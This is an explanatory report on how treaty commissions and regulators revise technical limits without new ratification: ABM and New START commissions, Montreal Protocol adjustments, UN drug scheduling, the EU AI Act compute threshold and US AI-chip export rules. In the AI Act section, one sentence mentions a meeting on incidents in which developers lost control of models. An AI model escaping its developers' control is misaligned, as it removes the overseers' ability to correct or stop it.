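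In 1996 the administration conceded that the agreement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change, but suggested that majorities in both houses of Congress could approve it. It also considered arguing that Congress had already done so, because the defence act for fiscal year 1996 used the same figures of 5 km/s and 3,500 kilometres. Many members of Congress replied that these figures were only part of the deal. In March 1997 the administration promised to submit the demarcation agreements to the Senate. When the agreements were signed that September, a US statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute still described them as "clarifying the line" between the two kinds of defence.

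The administration also maintained that the memorandum on successor states was not an amendment. The Senate forced it to submit the memorandum as well, by making this a condition of approving changes to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This also affected the demarcation agreements, which could take effect only together with the memorandum.

Clinton planned to send the whole package to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty that would have reduced both countries' strategic warheads. The parliament approved it in April 2000 but, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), made its entry into force conditional on American ratification of the 1997 agreements. The United States never ratified them, so neither the agreements nor START II took effect. President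 George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left it six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### Was the objection about procedure or policy?

A different procedure might not have saved the agreements, because many members of Congress opposed the policy behind them. The Congressional Research Service reports that members demanded a vote partly because they disliked the substance of the talks. Some hoped to turn a debate on the successor states into a review of the whole ABM Treaty, which they considered an obsolete obstacle to defending the country. In January 1995, 22 Republican senators praised the original American proposal as "clear and logical" but objected to restrictions that negotiators had discussed since.

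The House of Representatives' version of the 1996 defence bill would have written the line of 5 km/s and 3,500 kilometres into American law without waiting for Russia to agree. Its supporters were evidently willing to redefine the treaty's terms without a two-thirds vote in the Senate if they liked the result.

However, in 1994, before Republicans won their majority, Congress had asserted the Senate's right to approve substantive changes to the ABM Treaty. Some senators who supported the treaty also wanted a vote, to protect the Senate's constitutional role. The claim was therefore more than a pretext, though most of its support probably came from opponents of the policy. Once the administration accepted it, 34 of the 100 senators could block anything the commission agreed to.

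### New START's limit on technical changes

New START explicitly gave its Bilateral Consultative Commission the power to make technical changes. Under Article XV, the commission could agree on changes to the treaty's Protocol "that do not affect substantive rights or obligations" without using the amendment procedure. Any other change required an amendment, and therefore the Senate's consent. The US State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) describes this division of powers as established practice in arms control. The commission was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva. Its discussions were confidential, but its written agreements normally were not.

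The treaty itself limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The definitions were in the Protocol, so the commission could in principle change them. But a new definition that altered how many weapons a country could keep would have affected a substantive obligation. The treaty did not define "substantive" rights or obligations and named no outside body to decide which ones qualified, so the two governments had to agree on that as well.

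The commission could also resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon if either side raised the question. This power was potentially more important than changing the Protocol, because it concerned weapons the negotiators had not foreseen.

Ford noted another potential problem, which was that the commission could apparently redefine its own authority, because the rules on its powers were themselves in the Protocol. Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser to President George W. Bush, called the commission's power "troubling" and urged the Senate to forbid it to change the Protocol. Ford thought past commissions gave more reason to worry about deadlock than about secret deals.

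The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26 and chose a milder safeguard than Hadley's. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), covered commission meetings that would consider proposals on new kinds of weapon or on additional measures to make the treaty more effective. At least 15 days before such a meeting, the president had to consult the two leading members of the Foreign Relations Committee on whether the proposal was really an amendment. This let senators object before American officials had committed themselves, which senators had struggled to do in the 1990s.

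### The changes the commission made

The Bilateral Consultative Commission concluded eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Three of them relied on the power to make technical changes.

Agreement Number 7, for example, revised the list of radiation detectors that American inspectors could use in Russia, replacing two items in an annex with new descriptions of the neutron detectors and electronic counters. It also let both countries put seals on the carrying cases, and required inspectors to remove any detector that turned out to measure other kinds of radiation. The two commissioners signed it in Geneva on 11 April 2017, and it took effect the same day.

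Of the other two technical changes, one moved the deadline for a yearly discussion of missile test data to within 120 days of the start of the calendar year, and the other adjusted the reporting periods for 2018. The remaining five agreements covered matters such as equipment for playing back test data and a device for checking that a cover on American submarine missiles was in the right position.

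These agreements helped both governments carry out inspections and exchanges they had already accepted, without changing the number or type of weapons either could have. The demarcation agreements, by contrast, would have determined whether the US Navy could develop its faster interceptors and how far Russia could rely on its missiles to get through missile defenses. The commissioners could not settle those questions as clarifications. Their presidents had to break the deadlock, and the resulting agreements then needed the Senate's approval.

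The 1978 criteria are a partial exception, since they interpreted a central term of the ABM Treaty. But they left each government to judge its own tests, and because they are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much they restricted. Secrecy was harder to keep in the 1990s. The *Washington Times* printed the November 1995 framework within weeks, while the two sides were still negotiating over faster interceptors.

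### The end of New START

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more. The two governments agreed to the full five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). The commission could not extend the treaty further because the treaty itself set the limit. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The commission's agreements lapsed with it, except for the one on 2018 reporting dates, which had already ended.

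Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The United States showed no interest and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

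Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. The Kremlin's spokesman said he expected them to be long and held at expert level (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

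## Binding changes by majority vote in the ozone and drug treaties

The commissions under the American arms treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia could make changes only if both governments agreed. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the UN drug conventions, a majority of states can adopt a change that legally binds the others without ratification. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have changed their limits in this way at seven meetings, apparently without needing a vote. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs does vote, and in 2020 it changed the listing of cannabis by a margin of two votes.

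### Adjustments and amendments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet radiation. So do halons, which people use to put out fires. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit the production and consumption of eight of these chemicals. The protocol now covers nearly 100 chemicals, and every country has joined it.

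The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* can be changed by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment alters the size or timing of the cuts in a substance already on the list, and it binds all parties six months after the UN notifies them. A party that objects can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the protocol. Adding or removing a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, add chemicals by a shorter procedure than amendment.

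Negotiators included adjustments in the treaty because they knew the science was developing quickly and did not want to wait years for ratification whenever new findings showed that deeper cuts were needed, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a 25th-anniversary booklet from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

The original Montreal Protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons. In 1990 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase out both by 2000. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, they brought the dates forward. Developed countries now had to cut CFC consumption to 25 per cent of its 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, and halon consumption to zero from 1994. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, these adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, so the ban on new halons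 became binding about three months before it applied. The adjustments were technical changes in procedure, but they closed down whole product lines. The parties could still allow production for uses they agreed were essential.

The parties can also adjust the formula behind the limits. The protocol weights each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* corrected the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995. A country's use of 1,000 tonnes then counted as 600 weighted tonnes instead of 700. At the same meeting the parties tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early replacement for CFCs, by lowering one percentage in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8.

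The six-month wait begins only when the UN sends its notice. Adjustments have taken effect eight to ten months after adoption, according to the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The parties must also receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting where they consider it, so the whole process takes at least about 14 months.

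| Change | Adopted | In force | Days | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 | All parties |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 301 | All parties |
| Vienna adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 | All parties |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 808 | States that ratify |

The Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted as replacements for HCFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because HFCs were not on the list, the parties could not limit them by adjustment. The US Senate approved the amendment only in September 2022. By 7 November 2025, nine years after the amendment was adopted, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).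 Later adjustments to the HFC limits do not bind the other 29 either.

The amendment has had an effect despite slow ratification. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year. Most large producers had ratified by then.

### The voting rule and the habit of consensus

Article 2(9) of the protocol requires the parties to seek consensus on an adjustment first. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that this majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries voting.

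If 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote, adoption takes 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, although no single country has a veto. For example, if all the developing countries but only 25 of the developed ones voted in favour, the adjustment would fail despite having 125 of the 150 votes.

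The original safeguard, in the 1987 text, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. UNEP explains that this requirement gave the largest users too much power, so the parties replaced it in 1990.

The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. UNEP reported in 2012 that they had adopted all their decisions by consensus, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists only one later set of adjustments, from 2018. The parties avoid voting even on small matters. In November 2025, Russia opposed Czechia's candidacy for a seat on the committee that reviews compliance, and 24 countries spoke in support of Czechia. The parties met past midnight and then postponed the choice to an extraordinary meeting.

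The possibility of a vote may still have helped the parties agree, since a government that could lose has a reason to bargain over the terms instead of refusing. But the protocol offers no evidence of how a large producer would behave after being outvoted.

Deadlock also does less harm here than in most agreements, because the protocol contains a schedule of future cuts. If the parties cannot agree on an adjustment, the limits keep falling under the old schedule. A state that benefits from a loose limit can slow the cuts by withholding its agreement, but cannot stop them. The negotiators did not have to predict the right pace in 1987, because later negotiators could change it.

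### The assessment panels

The protocol requires the parties to base adjustments on expert assessments, which they must obtain at least every four years. The parties set up panels for this in 1989, and there are now three, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The panels, whose members are volunteers from governments, industry and civil society, can only assess and advise.

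The fixed timetable gives them more influence than this suggests. The limits come up for review without any government having to accuse another state or start a campaign, as it would to update the IAEA's annexes. The technology panel also answers the parties' questions every year, and its members attend the negotiations. At the November 2025 meeting, working groups often began with delegates questioning the experts.

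The halon phase-out shows why this advice mattered. In 1987 governments thought halons so essential for firefighting that they would agree only to a freeze. UNEP concludes that they had underestimated how quickly industry could find substitutes. A technical body that includes people from the industry can correct such a mistake, although its members may have a commercial interest in the answer.

The panels can also check what countries report against measurements of the gases in the atmosphere, whereas the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board depended on governments for information about the Novichoks. In 2025 the panels found that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and an industrial by-product, exceeded the reported and estimated amounts by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. They could not identify the cause. In response, the parties encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for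 more analysis at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new monitoring stations, and adopted no decision.

### An American court and the parties' later decisions

A change can bind a country under international law without being enforceable in its courts. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, concerned the pesticide methyl bromide. In 1997 the parties had adjusted the protocol so that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on later.

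The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes, covering 16 uses. Two expert bodies reviewed the request, and the parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, with 7,659 from new production and imports and 1,283 from existing stocks. They also told governments to take account of available stocks and to keep critical uses to the feasible minimum.

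The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the agency should have subtracted the stocks, reserved them for critical users and checked whether farmers could manage with less. The Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the protocol, and the protocol left the details to the parties, so NRDC argued that the parties' decisions limited what the agency could lawfully do. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed quantities and that the rest of the decisions' terms were only recommendations.

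The court ruled for the EPA. It held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, for three main reasons:

- The protocol did not suggest that such decisions would bind domestic courts. Its clause on critical uses was an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even in an ordinary contract.
- The decisions did not interpret unclear words in the treaty. They supplied details that the treaty lacked.
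- If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty changes without the Senate's approval. The court chose a reading that avoided this constitutional problem.

Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow. He compared the case with an earlier one in which a court had used a later agreement among airlines to interpret an ambiguous phrase in an aviation treaty. A decision that clarifies an existing definition might therefore carry more weight in court than one that fills a gap.

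Adjustments have a stronger claim to be American law than the decisions on critical uses, which both sides in the case agreed were not adjustments. Congress had defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and the Senate had approved a treaty that openly provided for them. The ABM Treaty offered no such shorter route for changes, and senators objected to losing their vote on them. But adjustments still raise the constitutional problem, because Congress would have accepted in advance rules that other governments helped to write later. The court did not have to decide that problem.

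Congress was cautious about future changes. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no faster. If a later adjustment had brought the deadline forward, it would have bound the United States internationally while US law kept the old date.

### How the drug conventions add a substance

Two UN treaties control most drugs. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers many others, including LSD, amphetamines and sedatives. Each sorts drugs into schedules, which determine the controls that governments must apply.

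An expert committee at the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance's effects, its potential for abuse and its medical value. WHO then sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 elected member states. The Commission decides for all parties to the drug conventions, most of which have no seat on it. The rules differ between the conventions.

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
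|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review | Any party, or WHO | Any party, or WHO |
| What the Commission can do | Accept or reject WHO's recommendation | Also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, but WHO's medical and scientific findings are decisive |
| Votes needed | Majority of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| When a change takes effect | When a party receives the notice | 180 days after the notice |
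| Control before a decision | The Commission can require it | Each party must consider it |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, for newly added substances |

To use the partial opt-out, a party must cite exceptional circumstances. It can then decline some of the controls on the new substance but must keep a minimum, including licences for manufacturers and penalties for illegal trade. Under either convention, a party can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, and the Council can reverse it.

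Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can place an unlisted substance under provisional control while experts are still reviewing it. Governments must then treat it as a Schedule I drug until the Commission reaches a decision. The Novichoks, by contrast, stayed off the chemical weapons schedules throughout the 600-day procedure.

The ordinary procedure can also be fast. In October 2024 the WHO committee recommended Schedule I controls for four nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. The Commission added them five months later, in March 2025, and no parliament had to ratify the change. This speed is possible because the committee usually meets in the autumn and the Commission votes the following spring.

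The Commission had already listed another nitazene in 2021 and several more in the years between. It lists these drugs one at a time, so an illegal manufacturer can alter the molecule and sell the new version until the Commission lists it too. Defining a whole family of molecules, as was done for the Novichoks, would cover many such variants in advance.

### The cannabis vote

The 1961 convention placed cannabis in Schedule I and also in Schedule IV, a stricter list for drugs that are especially harmful and have little medical value. Heroin is on both lists. In 2018 the WHO committee found that cannabis was not particularly likely to cause harm similar to that of the other Schedule IV drugs, and that cannabis preparations had shown therapeutic potential, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis from List* (2020). WHO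 sent its recommendations to the UN in January 2019, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's statement *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). The Commission considered them on 2 December 2020.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepted one recommendation under the 1961 convention and rejected four, according to its published decisions (2021). Several of the recommendations concerned THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis.

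| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
| Add THC to Schedule I | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol preparations with at most 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Add certain THC medicines to Schedule III | – | – | – | Rejected by consensus |

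The United States, India and most European members voted to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, while China, Russia, Japan and Brazil voted against. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed. The proposal would have fallen nine votes short under the two-thirds rule of the 1971 convention.

All five recommendations came from the same scientific committee, but the Commission's members judged them separately and gave no reasons. The 1961 convention lets members reject medical advice without explanation but not replace it with their own choice of schedule, so WHO has considerable control over which changes are possible. WHO's advice can also delay a political proposal. In 2015 WHO advised against a Chinese request to control ketamine under the 1971 convention because hospitals in poor countries rely on the drug as an anaesthetic, and the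 Commission then postponed the request.

UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* notes that cannabis had been in Schedule IV for 59 years. *UN Panorama* (2020), by the drug reform campaign group Transform, argues that the original classification was not based on scientific evaluation. The procedure could list a new opioid in months, but it did not require anyone to review existing entries.

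The vote bound the 25 countries that opposed it but required very little of them. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, and the convention allows governments to apply stricter controls than it requires, so those countries could leave their laws unchanged. Global Initiative's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote*, an analysis by a research group on organised crime, calls the reform technical and incremental but politically significant. The vote is weak evidence that outvoted states will accept a new burden. The nitazene listings imposed new duties, but few governments had reason to resist them.

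### What changes when security is at stake

Giving up CFCs did not make a country weaker than a rival that kept them. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported global limits in 1986. A fund pays for developing countries' conversion to substitutes, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for it for 2027 to 2029. Restrictions on trade with non-parties also made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Under these conditions a government could accept being outvoted on the next round of cuts.

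The rules let armed forces keep using the chemicals they needed. Halons protect aircraft from fire, and airlines and air forces still use one of them because they have no effective alternative. The protocol does not count recycled halon as new production, so the US military could build a reserve and keep using it after the 1994 deadline. In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to permit small amounts of HCFCs for a few purposes, including making rocket engines. The Montreal procedure has therefore never had to deprive a powerful state of a military capability it could not replace.

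The Novichok listing came closer to such a test because the other parties could have outvoted Russia. But the agents were already illegal as weapons, so Russia stood to lose secrecy more than any lawful military advantage.

A government that expects to lose such an advantage can insist on a veto before it joins. It can also leave after losing a vote, so a majority rule binds it only as long as it prefers membership to leaving. The Montreal Protocol allows a party to withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

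The double majority would not solve this problem for two rival powers. It protects large groups of countries from each other without giving any single country a veto. If each rival were its own group, both would have to approve every change, as in the arms treaty commissions. The schedule of automatic cuts, the regular assessments and provisional control are easier to transfer, because states can agree to them before anyone knows who would lose from a particular change.

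## Compute thresholds in AI law that an agency can change

Legislators who write a compute threshold into domestic law can let one agency update it, so countries don't have to agree on each change. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission had not done so by late November 2026. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, rewrote its limits on AI chips a year after introducing them, and has both tightened and loosened its controls since.

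### What the 10^25 threshold does

The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Every provider must document how it built its model. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A company may therefore train and sell a model above the threshold if it meets these extra duties, whereas a treaty ceiling would forbid training the model.

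Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

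The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Like the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this power limits the harm from an outdated threshold. But the criterion applies to every toxic chemical automatically, whereas the extra duties apply to a designated model only after the Commission has identified it and justified the designation.

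According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a panel of up to 60 outside experts can vote by simple majority to send a "qualified alert" about a model to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also request documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. An alert must give the relevant facts and reasons, and under *Article 90* the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate.

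The panel is a technical body that assesses, recommends and advises on how to classify models, but the Act gives it no formal right to propose a new threshold. The Commission appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force, so nobody could send an alert before then. In October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

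### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a Commission measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law. The procedure is in Article 97, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state, who cannot block the change.
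2. It adopts the delegated act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both say they will not.

Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object to a change only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority, so France and Germany could not stop a change on their own. The Commission can therefore make changes subject to a veto that is hard to use.

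A new threshold could take effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. Large training runs take about two to six months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. A developer could therefore begin a run under one threshold and finish it under another. The study suggests publishing projected ranges for the threshold in advance so that developers can plan.

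The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, and the power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, which prevents further changes but leaves earlier ones in force.

The Commission's duty to act is weaker than the word "shall" suggests, because the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. The article sets no date for a review and no measure of the state of the art. EU courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, but there the Commission had missed a legal deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to show that a change was necessary.

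### How the planned update stalled

In July 2025 the Commission intended to brief member states on 18 September about its plans for the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably fuller than the one already in the Act.

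The Commission was preparing a wider simplification of EU digital rules at the time, but preferred to keep the threshold separate because the Commission could change the figure on its own. The reform it proposed that November did not change the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

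The European Parliament and the Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the part of the reform that concerns AI, on 8 July 2026. It gave the Commission two new powers to adopt delegated acts but did not change the threshold in Article 51 of the Act. Legislators left that number to the Commission, which has not changed it either.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document from February 2026 gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. But the headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not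 committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to cross it. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 with the original threshold.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot confidently place below that level. The list counts a base model and its later variants as one. It ends in mid-2025, so the total is higher now.

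The count is approximate because several models could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and nine of these are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It derived some of the estimates from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute.

The largest AI models now far exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or twice the threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

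### Whether to raise, keep or replace the figure

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think regulators should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have stayed above the higher threshold, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Both listed models from the French company Mistral would have dropped below it, which helps to explain France's position.

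A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would limit the number of covered models only for a short time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

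The main argument against raising the compute threshold is that algorithms are becoming more efficient, so a tenfold increase might exempt models more capable than those the negotiators wanted to cover. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose, and Article 51 supports both sides. Its reference to algorithmic improvements suggests a lower threshold, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a higher one as those models improve.

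Erben and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but they would lower it only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They would rather have the Commission designate the few smaller models that cause concern. That approach depends on the Commission finding those models in time.

The regulator's capacity also matters. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) adds that public authorities have to compete with companies for AI specialists. A small unit cannot examine hundreds of models closely, which favours a higher threshold. But it would also struggle to find dangerous models below the threshold, and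 a low threshold shifts much of that work to providers, who must notify the Commission and assess their own models. The case for keeping 10^25 is strongest if the Commission can accept many notifications and look closely at only a few.

The Commission could replace the fixed figure with a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, which would have given 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. However, developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and they could not know in advance where it would be. The formula would also miss models that become dangerous through better methods instead of more compute.

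Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing compute thresholds twice a year, with an optional extra review after a breakthrough. They tentatively prefer to give this task to a permanent expert body that follows developments continuously. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, or by a factor of about 2 to 2.2 every six months, so each new threshold would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next review.

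Another option is a threshold based on how many people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection of studies, proposes a way to measure this. Bias in a widely used model can affect a whole society even if the model is not especially capable. But a provider can estimate compute before training and cannot know how many users a model will attract until after its release, so reach is more useful as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

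### American limits on AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can change its limits on chips without a vote in Congress. The law also exempts it from the usual duty to invite public comments before a rule takes effect. On 7 October 2022 it introduced a licence requirement for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was at least 4,800.
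- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence. Their slower connections were a disadvantage when thousands of chips trained a model together.

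The bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023, 375 days after announcing the first limits, and the new rule took effect a month later. It dropped the condition on data exchange and defined Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can theoretically perform. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts two operations. The A800 performs 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

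2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

This exceeds 4,800, so the A800 now needed a licence. Unlike the Wassenaar measure of computer speed, TPP counts operations on short numbers.

The bureau also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, a problem that American auditors had raised about computers in 2000. It therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The 2023 rule set these limits for data-centre chips going to China:

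| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which can then require a licence |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which can then require a licence |

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory, which is useful for running trained models. The bureau had not limited memory speed.

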